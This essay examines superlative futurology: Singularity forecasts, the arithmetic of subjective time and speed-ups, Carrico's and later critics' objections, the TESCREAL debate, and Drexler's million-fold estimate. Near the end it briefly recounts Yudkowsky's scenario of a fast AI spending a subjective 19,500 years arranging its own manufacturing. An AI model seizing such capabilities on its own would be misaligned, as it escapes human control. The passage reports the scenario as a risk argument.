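# Superlative Futurology: Enormous Predictions about the Singularity and Their Critics

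## What is superlative futurology?

Superlative futurology is Dale Carrico's name for forecasts that inflate ordinary hopes about technology into promises of superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. In his essay *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), Carrico, a rhetorician, contrasts it with the everyday futurology of think tanks and boardrooms and treats it as a faith that passes for science. The label is hostile, yet *The Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (Carrico, 2009) quotes the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov calling the three "super" words "a perfect summary of what we want and need".

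This style of forecast is older than its name. In September 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list argued for two weeks about machines smarter than people, and a web page reprints fifteen of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, defended a scenario of ever-faster computers against the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote that the scenario made its point "via the old standby of 'It's a billion years of subjective time!'" Yudkowsky thought the underlying argument was sound, but people on the list evidently knew the line well.

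The Extropians were an online circle of techno-optimists and libertarians in the 1990s. *A double feature on the extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the prominent members. The group had been playing with such numbers for a while. In January 1997 Mitchell Porter wondered how much subjective time would pass between the first machine equal to a human mind and the fastest machine possible, using a millionfold speed as an example of the upper limit. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Upload subjective time, baby universes, quantum Moore's law*, replied that using mathematics to model a Singularity was "ridiculous... fun, but still ridiculous".

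### The vocabulary

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits. For example, a transhumanist would like medicine to aim to extend a patient's life by a thousand years, rather than the decade a heart surgeon hopes for.

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than humans make change too fast or too strange to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its usual sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. As an example, he described science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future", where they could no longer guess what came next.

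An intelligence explosion is one way to reach that wall. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. For example, a program that writes software better than its makers do could write an improved version of itself, which could then do the same, and the makers would no longer be involved.

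The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized these ideas in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which dated human-level machine intelligence to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045. Kurzweil also hopes to bring back his dead father. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) opens with his plan to feed a computer fifty boxes of his father's letters, bills and music, send tiny robots to fetch DNA from the grave, and send more into Kurzweil's own brain to collect memories of him.

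People have never agreed on what "Singularity" covers. Hanson complained in the 1998 exchange that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky parodied the confusion in biblical style, writing that each man sees the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it". The usage loosened again in 2026. In July Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". In October Clark (2026), a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, called it evident in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, that the world was in the early stages. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) noted that nobody was arguing from a shared definition, because none exists. Good had meant a loop of machine design that runs faster than people can follow. Altman had written a year earlier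 only of a "larval version" of such self-improvement, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*.

Uploading means copying a brain's working structure into a computer, which then runs as that mind. If it worked, a program with a woman's memories and temper could be answering her letters the day after her brain was scanned. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated that the first upload would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and might come around 2040 if progress continued at the same rate. After that, he wrote, "you just speed up the uploadee".

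The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human brain a machine mind would run. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which an upload runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and, watching the world through a camera, sees everything slow down a thousandfold. A cup that takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table would seem to the upload to fall for nearly seven minutes.

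The modest version of superintelligence is a mind that only thinks faster than ours, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity." He reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would produce a human insight.

### Time and scale

Enormous numbers get into these forecasts in two ways. One is to compress time, and the other is to enlarge scale.

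Writers in this literature use "subjective time" to mean physical time multiplied by the speed-up factor, so a subjective year lasts one physical year divided by that factor. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at a speed-up of a million, a subjective year takes 31.5 seconds, which the forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* rounds to thirty. This calculation doesn't show whether that time would feel like a year to the mind in question.

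The division is easy to get wrong. In *Big Bang is Bunk*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a correspondent who hoped to live for a few billion years that, at a speed-up of a hundred million, "a billion years will occupy approximately five minutes". It would actually take ten years. Fitting a billion years into five minutes requires a speed-up of about 10^14, a million times larger. This was a casual email sent at 2:30 a.m., and the error doesn't undermine the idea. It does suggest that intuition is little help at these magnitudes, where ten years and five minutes sound equally fantastic.

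The factor can also be less than one. Hanson has estimated how slow the slowest uploads might be, and AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives the middle estimate as a tenth of a billionth of human speed. A mind running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have lived through about a year.

More recent writers tend to use smaller speedup factors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI could compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, a speedup of somewhere between ten and a few hundred times. However, this forecast is about progress rather than thinking speed, and an AI that did a year of thinking in half a minute would not necessarily make a year of progress in that time.

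Enlarging the scale means adding up more lives, with more people alive at once, for longer, and in more places. It doesn't require fast minds. Suppose a trillion people are alive at any one time for a million years, and each lives for a century. That gives ten thousand successive lifetimes and 10^16 lives in all, compared with about 10^11 humans born so far. Uploading would make it easier to increase the number of lives, since a computer can copy a program. *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's blog series on Cold Takes, has chapters on "digital people" and on what instant cloning would do to the world economy.

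Those lives may go well or badly, and the multiplication works the same way for both. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad the effects of AI could be. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has yet existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* considers how AI could affect future suffering.

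Time and scale then combine in a single product. Write *N* for the number of minds that run side by side, *T* for the physical years they run, and *k* for the speed-up factor:

person-years = *N* × *T* × *k*

| Case | Minds (*N*) | Physical years (*T*) | Speed-up (*k*) | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today, for one year | 8 × 10^9 | 1 | 1 | 8 × 10^9 |
| One fast upload, for one year | 1 | 1 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
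| A billion uploads, for ten years | 10^9 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^13 |
| A trillion fast uploads, for a century | 10^12 | 100 | 10^6 | 10^20 |

Only the top row describes anything real. The bottom row fits into one century as many person-years as today's population would live in 12.5 billion years, which is close to the age of the universe. This total depends on three round numbers, and an error in any of them changes it proportionally. If the speed-up is a thousand times too high, so is the total.

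*N* and *k* also depend on the same hardware. A computer that can run one mind at a thousand times human speed could run roughly a thousand minds at ordinary speed, so a forecaster who makes both numbers large has to assume enough machines for both. For the total to carry moral weight, a year of experience that takes half a minute must also count as much as one that takes a year. Some people would accept that, but it is an ethical premise that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

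### Possible, likely, worth acting on

Arguments about such forecasts tend to run three questions together. Is the outcome possible? Is it likely? Should it guide what people do now?

Whether something is possible depends on logic and physics. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims, on a page headed *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions. A footnote derives a factor of 10,000 from the switching speed of transistors and describes it as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible. This figure does not imply a date or a probability. Carrico complains that transhumanists fall back on "possible in principle" when nobody can say how to do the thing in practice.

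A forecast needs a deadline and a list of conditions before anyone can judge how likely it is. For example, the essay on future suffering from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a chance of maybe 75 percent that humans will build at least a human-level AI within about 300 years, if no major disaster intervenes. That estimate leaves out uploads, speed-up factors and trillions of minds, and adding any of them to the forecast can only lower the figure. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion, refuse to tell detailed stories about the future because a story with many probable steps may be improbable as a whole. Ten independent steps that each have a 90 percent chance have about a 35 percent chance of all happening.

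Vinge claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbade the work would only ensure that someone else did it first. His conclusion is only as strong as that claim about competition. Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up".

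Whether a forecast should guide action also depends on whether anyone can change the outcome. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each would fare) and its probability, and adds that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make that probability significantly greater or smaller. Staff at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would come or whether it would go well. They similarly remarked that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

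So a person can think an outcome unlikely and still prepare for it, as a family does when it buys fire insurance. Other outcomes are almost certain but require no action this decade, such as the Sun making the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years.

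## What did Dale Carrico and later social critics object to?

Carrico doubts that superlative forecasts are even the kind of statement that could guide action. He developed this view in two essays of 2007, a blog post of August 2009 and his 2013 paper. Later critics made overlapping arguments about the companies that were by then spending billions of dollars on AI. Carrico and these critics all charge that the forecasts are a religion in disguise, distract people from present harms, and serve the powerful.

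### Ordinary problems, superlative answers

Carrico thinks most futurology is mainstream work, such as World Bank reports, white papers and TED talks, that identifies trends and sketches scenarios. He distrusts both. He sees a trend as a story somebody tells after the fact, and he thinks people who extend it into the future are usually recommending something while appearing to describe it. He sees a scenario as science fiction with a setting but no plot or characters. He does not object to foresight itself, since every science builds models and people can use a good model to predict what will happen.

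Carrico studies superlative futurology, the fringe of the field, because he thinks it exaggerates the faults of respectable forecasting enough for anyone to see them. He sees a continuum between advertisers who sell anti-ageing cream by showing a young model next to a computer-drawn DNA helix and people who expect to live forever as software.

On Carrico's account, each superlative starts from a real problem, which the futurist replaces with a much grander project. For example, keeping intruders out of a hospital's computer network is fiddly work that never ends, and the futurist replaces it with building a mind capable of solving that problem and all the others. In the same way, medical research and access to health care become immortality, and arguments about public welfare become machines that make everything so cheap that the arguments are no longer needed.

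Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, matched the three ambitions with three attributes that theologians give God. He argued that the ambitions inspire passion because of these theological ideas, and that they make sense only to the extent that they rest on ordinary work.

| Attribute of God | Superlative ambition | Worldly counterpart | Everyday examples |
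|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Knowledge that people can justify to each other | Network security, user-friendly software |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Health care that patients consent to | Medical research, access to treatment |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Common wealth | Welfare administration |

Theologians have long struggled to reconcile God's omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness. If God already knows everything that will happen, it is hard to see how God could do otherwise, and a God both all-powerful and all-good ought not to permit so much suffering. Carrico thinks the technological versions inherit this incoherence. However, I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines avoids the problem, because it needs only a machine that is better than any person, which is a coherent idea. Carrico grants that no technology could deliver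 literal omniscience. His pairing of omnipotence with long life is also loose, since someone could live for a thousand years and stay powerless. By 2013 he had replaced "superlongevity" in that row with "supercapacitation", which also covers enhancement and uploading. The table is better at explaining why these ideas excite people than at proving that they make no sense.

### Goals or signals of belonging

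Anissimov welcomed the three aims and called them "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress", provided that humanity does not blow itself up or fall under a global fundamentalist dictatorship. He did not guarantee that anyone now alive would see them achieved, but he saw no reason not to try, since a new technology has to reach someone before it can reach everyone.

Carrico replied on his blog, Amor Mundi, that these are not goals, because a goal changes what a person does. Someone who wants to cut infections in a hospital will look at how the staff wash their hands. Someone who wants to live for thousands of years has nothing in particular to do next except tell other people about it, which marks the speaker as a member of a group. Carrico compares such statements to a congregation's "let's be worthy of Paradise". He is an atheist who does not look down on religious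 people, and he is fond of science fiction, so he doesn't mind people enjoying these hopes together, but he objects when they present them as science or policy.

He then puts a dilemma to Anissimov. If "superlongevity" only means better medicine, "superintelligence" better software and "superabundance" better manufacturing, then almost everybody already agrees with these goals, millions of people are already working on them, and nobody needs a movement. If the words mean something at odds with what doctors, programmers and engineers are doing, then the movement cannot claim the authority of their science.

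It is fair to ask this of anyone who talks about living forever, but I think the dilemma leaves out many aims that are both specific and contested. These fall between better health care, which everyone wants, and thousand-year lives, which nobody knows how to deliver. A biologist might want to slow ageing itself, for example, rather than treat cancer, heart disease and dementia one at a time. Many doctors would call that a poor use of money, but the biologist can still give a drug to mice and see whether they live longer, so the work can be science even though its aim departs from established practice.

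Carrico also cites the lack of scientific consensus around these ideas. But consensus usually comes at the end of research. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, when nobody knew how to detect it, and experimenters found it only in 1956. In *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review of two books about transhumanism and its opponents, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) quotes Pauli's motto, "Only those who wager can win". He found it in a 2018 article by the science writer Adam Becker, whose later book he was reviewing.

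An ambitious aim can guide research before experts agree on it if researchers can tell from it what to try next and what would count as failure. The neutrino passed this test. Pauli proposed it to account for energy that seemed to vanish in a kind of radioactive decay, so physicists knew what the particle had to do and could work out how to look for it. "Superlongevity", such as a thousand-year life, doesn't pass the test on its own, but a programme to slow ageing in mice does.

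Superintelligence is a harder case. In 2009 Carrico fairly remarked that Yudkowsky and his colleagues led no established scientific field. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan is as critical of them as Carrico was and compares their early writing to medieval theology. But he concedes that their abstract reasoning clarified questions of control and long-term risk, which later helped more grounded work on AI policy and safety. If he is right, a distant aim changed what some people worked on years before most experts took it seriously.

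Carrico's fallback argument, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, is that even if something like radical life extension arrived one day, it would come through a long series of piecemeal struggles over funding, testing and regulation. Arguing about the end state years in advance, he writes, would clarify none of them. He is probably right about how it would arrive, but somebody has to decide which pieces to work on, and a distant aim can affect that choice.

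Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agrees in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) that superlatives are nonsensical and do practical harm, but denies that transhumanism depends on them. Carrico had suggested that transhumanism without exaggeration would amount to his own politics of universal health care and free choice about one's body. Cannon compares a transhumanism that hopes for open-ended improvement to theologies of a god who progresses rather than one who is perfect from the start. In his view, criticism of absolute attributes applies to neither.

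Cannon accepts the word "religious" and thinks the religious attitude is a strength because it moves people to act who would otherwise do nothing. He bets that something like transhumanism or Mormonism will outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". Despite the tone of their exchange, he and Carrico both think transhumanism can work as a faith. Carrico's stated objection is to a faith that claims to be a science.

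### "The Future" and futurity

Carrico capitalises "The Future" when he means one group's picture of what is coming, based on its own wishes and fears. He contrasts it with "futurity", his word for the openness of the present. People who share a world want and know different things, so nobody can predict what will come of their arguments and joint efforts. He takes this from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought every political act resembles a birth because it starts something whose consequences no one can foresee.

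The mistake Carrico describes is clearest in claims that technology is accelerating. He argues that there is no such thing as technology in general, only many particular technologies, and at any moment some are speeding up, some are stalling and some are disappearing. People who say that "technology" is accelerating treat thousands of decisions about money, law and research as if they were a natural process like the weather. Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can happen and Anissimov's phrase "seemingly inevitable" are clear examples.

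*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes the same complaint about two more recent essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. One device in this writing is to divide history into named Ages, with AGI as the next in the series. This makes AGI seem inevitable and leaves out the particular firms and investors who chose to build it.

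Carrico finds the same error among people who fear technology. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis warned of a class of "Conditioners" who would engineer human nature. Carrico shares Lewis's worry that power over nature usually means the power of some people over others, but he thinks Lewis believed the engineers' boasts too readily. He also thinks enthusiasts and alarmists often help each other by agreeing on how powerful the technology is.

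Arendt's remedy was for scientists to explain their work well enough for everyone affected to argue about it in ordinary language. O'Sullivan takes a similar view of AI, arguing that citizens can decide whether police should use predictive software without knowing how engineers train it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

These objections still allow forecasting. A forecaster can say that AGI is likely by some date if companies keep spending at the present rate, which leaves people free to change that rate. The futurity argument counts against forecasts that leave out such choices.

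### Disguised religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, popularised the phrase "apocalyptic AI" for the idea that some writing about robots and computers follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes that pattern in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the body is weak and mortal, technology will free the mind from it, and upheaval must come before a new paradise.

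Michel Bauwens, who founded the P2P Foundation, reached a similar view in the late 1990s while working on a three-hour documentary about transhumanists. His atheist colleague was delighted by a movement that promised transcendence without religion, but Bauwens concluded that it was largely a religious project whose followers refused to recognise their own motives.

The best-known recent version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their main paper on it in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a near relative of extropianism), rationalism (here, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning), effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism. Gebru and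 Torres treat these as one overlapping bundle that drives the race to build AGI.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the critics' case that the bundle shares a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, in which an AGI with the right values would solve all our problems and one with the wrong values would bring doom. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" with room for a "clash of eschatologies", or rival beliefs about how history ends. On this view, the people who want to speed AI up and the people who fear it disagree about that ending but share almost all their other beliefs. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, adds that the threat of apocalypse has spurred the bundle's members to develop AGI first.

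Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, grants part of this in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan compares the situation to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech, even though they seem to disagree about everything. In the same way, Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths, both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will get strange soon. But Brennan objects when Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in living forever.

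Brennan points out that atheists have looked for purpose in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in this. Brennan is in favour of religion if working together for a better world is enough to make a community a religion.

Critics who call the belief a religion make several different accusations. One is that its story follows a familiar pattern. This is weak evidence, since a surgeon who warns of a painful month before recovery is telling the same kind of story. Another is that the belief comforts people. It is hard to conclude much from this, as an exchange from November 2007 shows. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist, had argued that nothing is supernatural, that bodies and minds are therefore machines, and that engineers will someday move a person's mind to better hardware. He guessed that this would happen by the end of this century or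 in the next. He did not expect to live to see it, but he had signed up to have his body frozen after death because he thought any finite probability was better than zero.

Carrico disputes the middle step in his reply, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, published. Scientists can study a storm or a forest that nobody designed, so "not supernatural" does not mean "machine". People who call the body a machine have already partly assumed that an engineer could build a better one. This objection to the argument is sound, although uploading might still be possible for other reasons. Prisco's remark about probability is also weak, because a tiny chance is worth pursuing only if the sacrifice is small enough.

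Carrico then quotes Prisco as writing that "This [belief] makes me happy", and welcomes the honesty. Carrico added the word "belief". In the passage Carrico quotes earlier in the same essay, Prisco wrote that he was happy for his grandchildren, who would live in an interesting world. Prisco may well have found comfort in his beliefs, but the altered quotation is poor evidence for it.

The most damaging accusation, if true, is that believers keep their forecasts whatever happens. Carrico makes it when he lists failed promises, from electricity "too cheap to meter" to the paperless office, and writes that none of them matters to futurologists. A critic can support it only by checking what particular people predicted and whether they changed their minds afterwards, not by comparing their books with scripture.

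Gebru and Torres also trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of Gebru's institute, DAIR, they write that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of that movement remain widespread among people building AGI. Jaiswal reports that, as evidence, they quote leading figures and point to support in these circles for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. Any such prejudices today matter whatever their source, but it is hard to see why someone who does not share them should answer for the eugenicists of the 1920s.

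Carrico's earlier argument about eugenics asks who decides what counts as an "enhanced" human being, and it does not depend on ancestry. A person who trains for years to win races gains some abilities and gives up others, and people reasonably disagree about whether the trade is worth it. He thinks anyone who speaks of enhancement as though its meaning were obvious has decided the matter for other people. He says the same of conservatives who would ban safe, wanted treatments to protect "natural" humanity.

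### Distraction from present harms

Carrico's first charge, in 2007, was that superlative talk is so unrealistic and sensational that it spoils public discussion of technology when that discussion is urgently needed. As examples, he later asserted, without measuring either effect, that loose talk about "playing God" has helped to keep money from medical research, and that Drexler's vision of molecular machines has made it nearly impossible to talk sensibly about funding or regulating real work at the nanoscale.

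By the 2020s critics were making this complaint about AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that many AI ethics researchers see the focus on extinction as elitist. In their view, algorithms harm minorities first, and rich people worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster likely to affect them.

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. He describes how Amazon uses software to choose warehouse workers' routes, time their bathroom breaks and fire those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at violence and child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it out. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. He argues that governments have also turned their attention away from these harms, aiming their strictest rules at large future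 models.

O'Sullivan's evidence for that last step is mixed. He cites Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, but notes that it also covered civil rights and labour. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, eleven months before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. These examples show that governments attended to both kinds of risk. He would need evidence that work on one took time or money from the other to show distraction.

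Brennan thinks the quarrel is really about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe it might kill everyone within thirty years. If the danger is real, attention to it isn't a distraction, so a critic who dismisses the danger by calling it a distraction has assumed what they need to prove.

O'Sullivan's stronger argument avoids this circularity. He wants workers to have a say over the software that manages them, communities to govern their own data, and developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. He points out that none of these proposals depends on whether AGI arrives. Someone very worried about superintelligence could support all of them, and many such people already want the last.

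Becker states the charge most generally in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that Silicon Valley leaders promise. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Becker writes that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that more energy, technology or intelligence probably won't solve them. Jaiswal's summary of Gebru and Torres opens with a similar point, that hunger and war do not persist simply because people lack intelligence.

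There is a good deal of truth in this. The world already grows enough food, and Brennan too blames modern famines on bad government. But Brennan notes that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, and that 96 percent do now. That improvement took vaccines and better farming as well as public health systems and political will.

Ćirković replies that Becker defines technology too narrowly. He cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world", and argues that technology, properly understood, includes social solutions. That is a fair point about the word, but Becker could accept the wider definition and still say that building a faster computer doesn't settle who gets what.

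### Service to the powerful

In the 2013 paper, Carrico calls futurologists the typical intellectuals of an economic order that favours those already on top. He borrows the critic Roland Barthes's idea of myth as a way of speaking that makes a changeable arrangement look natural, so people who hear that an outcome is inevitable stop asking who chose it.

O'Sullivan applies this to AI companies. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He thinks a forecast of AGI within five to twenty years is especially useful to them because it is close enough to justify enormous investment and far enough off to delay accountability. Microsoft put 13 billion dollars into OpenAI. Investors who believe a company is building humanity's last invention may not ask when it will make a profit.

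The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a contract in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create 100 billion dollars in profits. This is a strange definition for a machine that is supposed to transform civilisation, and it supports the suspicion that the term means different things in public and in business.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can fully test the safety of a system that is supposed to do anything. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but such a system has no defined set of uses to test. Companies still describe themselves as safety organisations because they talk about extinction, and Gebru and Torres think this helps them avoid responsibility for products that already do harm. The testing problem would exist even if companies did not do this.

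*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how both hope and fear can turn investment into a moral duty. OpenAI presents its work as a way through "massive risks". Andreessen, who wants no constraints, calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Yudkowsky fits this picture badly, because he shares most of the premises but concludes that research should stop, which would ruin the companies. O'Sullivan writes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, which fairly describes Altman but not everyone who makes the forecast. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour, staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes from this that it was never about saving humanity. The episode does show who held the power, but it is weaker evidence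 of whether the people who lost believed what they said.

### Ćirković's reply to Becker

Ćirković thinks Becker has contradicted himself, because if superintelligent AI is an impossible fantasy, there is no need for heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. He makes the same complaint about space, since Becker writes that we are not leaving Earth but also warns that trying to leave will drain money from worthier causes.

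The point about space does not work. People can lose a lot of money on an impossible project, as investors in perpetual motion machines have. There is also no contradiction in regulating the attempt to build superintelligence if the attempt itself does damage, by using up electricity or by putting untestable products on the market. Gebru and Torres take this position. Ćirković's objection does hold against a critic who says both that superintelligence cannot exist and that the law must protect us from it.

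Becker and Ćirković also disagree about Mars. Becker argues that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs struck again, people would have a far better chance on Earth than in the kind of Mars base Elon Musk wants to build. Everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars definitely would without supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that every settlement depends on its founders at first, and that the sooner this stage begins, the sooner it will end. He compares Becker's reasoning to that of a Sumerian who has seen only stone wheels and concludes that a country without the right stone can never have carts. Becker is right about any base that engineers could build soon. Ćirković's claim that colonists would "almost certainly" become self-sufficient is the point in dispute, and to support it he refers readers to the space advocate Robert Zubrin.

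Near the end of his book, Becker asks what people should hope for if not an immortal future in space, and answers that he doesn't know. Ćirković treats this as an admission of intellectual bankruptcy, but a critic can show that a plan is bad without having a better one.

### Do origins and beneficiaries matter?

Ćirković notes that a foundation grant supported Becker's book, which refers to the "kept futurists" of Silicon Valley. Each side can point to the other's funding, but this doesn't show who is right about Mars or machine intelligence, because a belief may have a disreputable source and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea partly because it reminded them of Genesis. They accepted it after 1965, when astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot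 early universe should have left behind.

Origins and interests do matter when a belief rests on somebody's word. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and the head of an AI company announces that it will. If he would announce this 90 percent of the time when it was true and 80 percent of the time when it was false, because it helps him raise money, your estimate should rise only to about 11 percent. If an engineer with nothing to gain would say the same thing 90 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 50 percent. The executive's interest makes his announcement weak evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before. Anyone who wants to know more has to examine the technology itself.

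Forecasts about what people will build can affect whether they build it, which is awkward for the critics. O'Sullivan argues that the prophecy of superintelligence is self-fulfilling because it draws money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. Gebru and Torres also hold that these ideologies drive the race. If they are right, Carrico was wrong in 2009 to say that superlative beliefs have no effect on conduct beyond signalling membership. And if the beliefs attract enough money and talent, their popularity with rich investors is a reason to think at least some of their predictions are more likely to come true.

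## Could millions of subjective years fit into seconds?

To fit a million subjective years into one second, a mind would have to run about 32 trillion times faster than a human brain. No machine with as many parts as a brain could run that fast, because light would take too long to cross it. A million-fold speed-up would fit eleven and a half subjective days into one second, and no known law of physics forbids it. Most of the famous claims about fast minds use a factor of a million or less, and they go back to a calculation from 1986.

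### Drexler's million

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects atom by atom. In chapter 5 he estimated how fast a machine would think if assemblers built it on the plan of a human brain. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next, takes thousandths of a second to respond, and experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than a hundred metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Because the switches would have to wait for signals to arrive, Drexler took the smaller ratio and concluded that a brainlike electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain.

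His figure for nerves was slightly too low for the fastest fibres and too high for the rest. BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives speeds of 120 metres a second for the fastest nerve fibres in monkeys and 0.3 for the slowest. Light is 2.5 million times faster than the first and a billion times faster than the second. The entry also helps to explain why brains use slow fibres. The fastest fibres take up about 40,000 times as much space per unit of length as the slowest, so a skull has no room for many of them.

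Drexler called the estimate crude. Synapses are more complex than switches because they change their structure as a person learns, and some appear and disappear over time. He proposed surrounding each electronic switch with a tiny mechanical computer and an assembler that would rebuild the switch as needed. His speed estimate was therefore based on existing electronics, but his design needed machines that did not yet exist in order to learn. In the book's foreword, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, compared long-range prediction to a tall, slender tower of reasoning and advised supporting each step in several different ways. The millionfold estimate has two supports, both based on the speed of components.

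Drexler thought the device would fit into less than a cubic centimetre, where shorter wires would push the factor past ten million. Heat would be a problem, so he described a slower version that engineers could cool. It would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of channels lined with circuits. Cables would bring in 15 megawatts, and a pipe would carry off three tons of boiling-hot water a minute. Every ten seconds, the machine would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year.

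Drexler's arithmetic is correct. A brain uses about 15 watts, and a million times that is 15 megawatts. Three tons of water a minute will absorb that much heat if the water enters at about 28°C and leaves at boiling point. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is about 2,800 hours, close to the 2,920 hours a year that an engineer works at eight hours a day, every day. Other writers give 31 seconds for a year because they count all 24 hours of each day. However, Drexler assumed that the machine would think as efficiently as a brain, and he counted design work as thinking alone, with no waiting for tests.

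### The factor after Drexler

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006, published as a book chapter in 2008) made the million-fold speedup famous among people who worry about AI. He argued that engineers could in principle build a brain a million times faster than ours without shrinking it, cooling it or using quantum computing. A human mind at that speed would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He then imagined an AI that takes about a week to arrange its own means of manufacturing, which he calculated as 19,500 years of thinking at that speed.

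A week would contain about 19,200 subjective years. Yudkowsky seems to have used 31 seconds per subjective year instead of 31.56. The error is under two percent and doesn't affect his argument.

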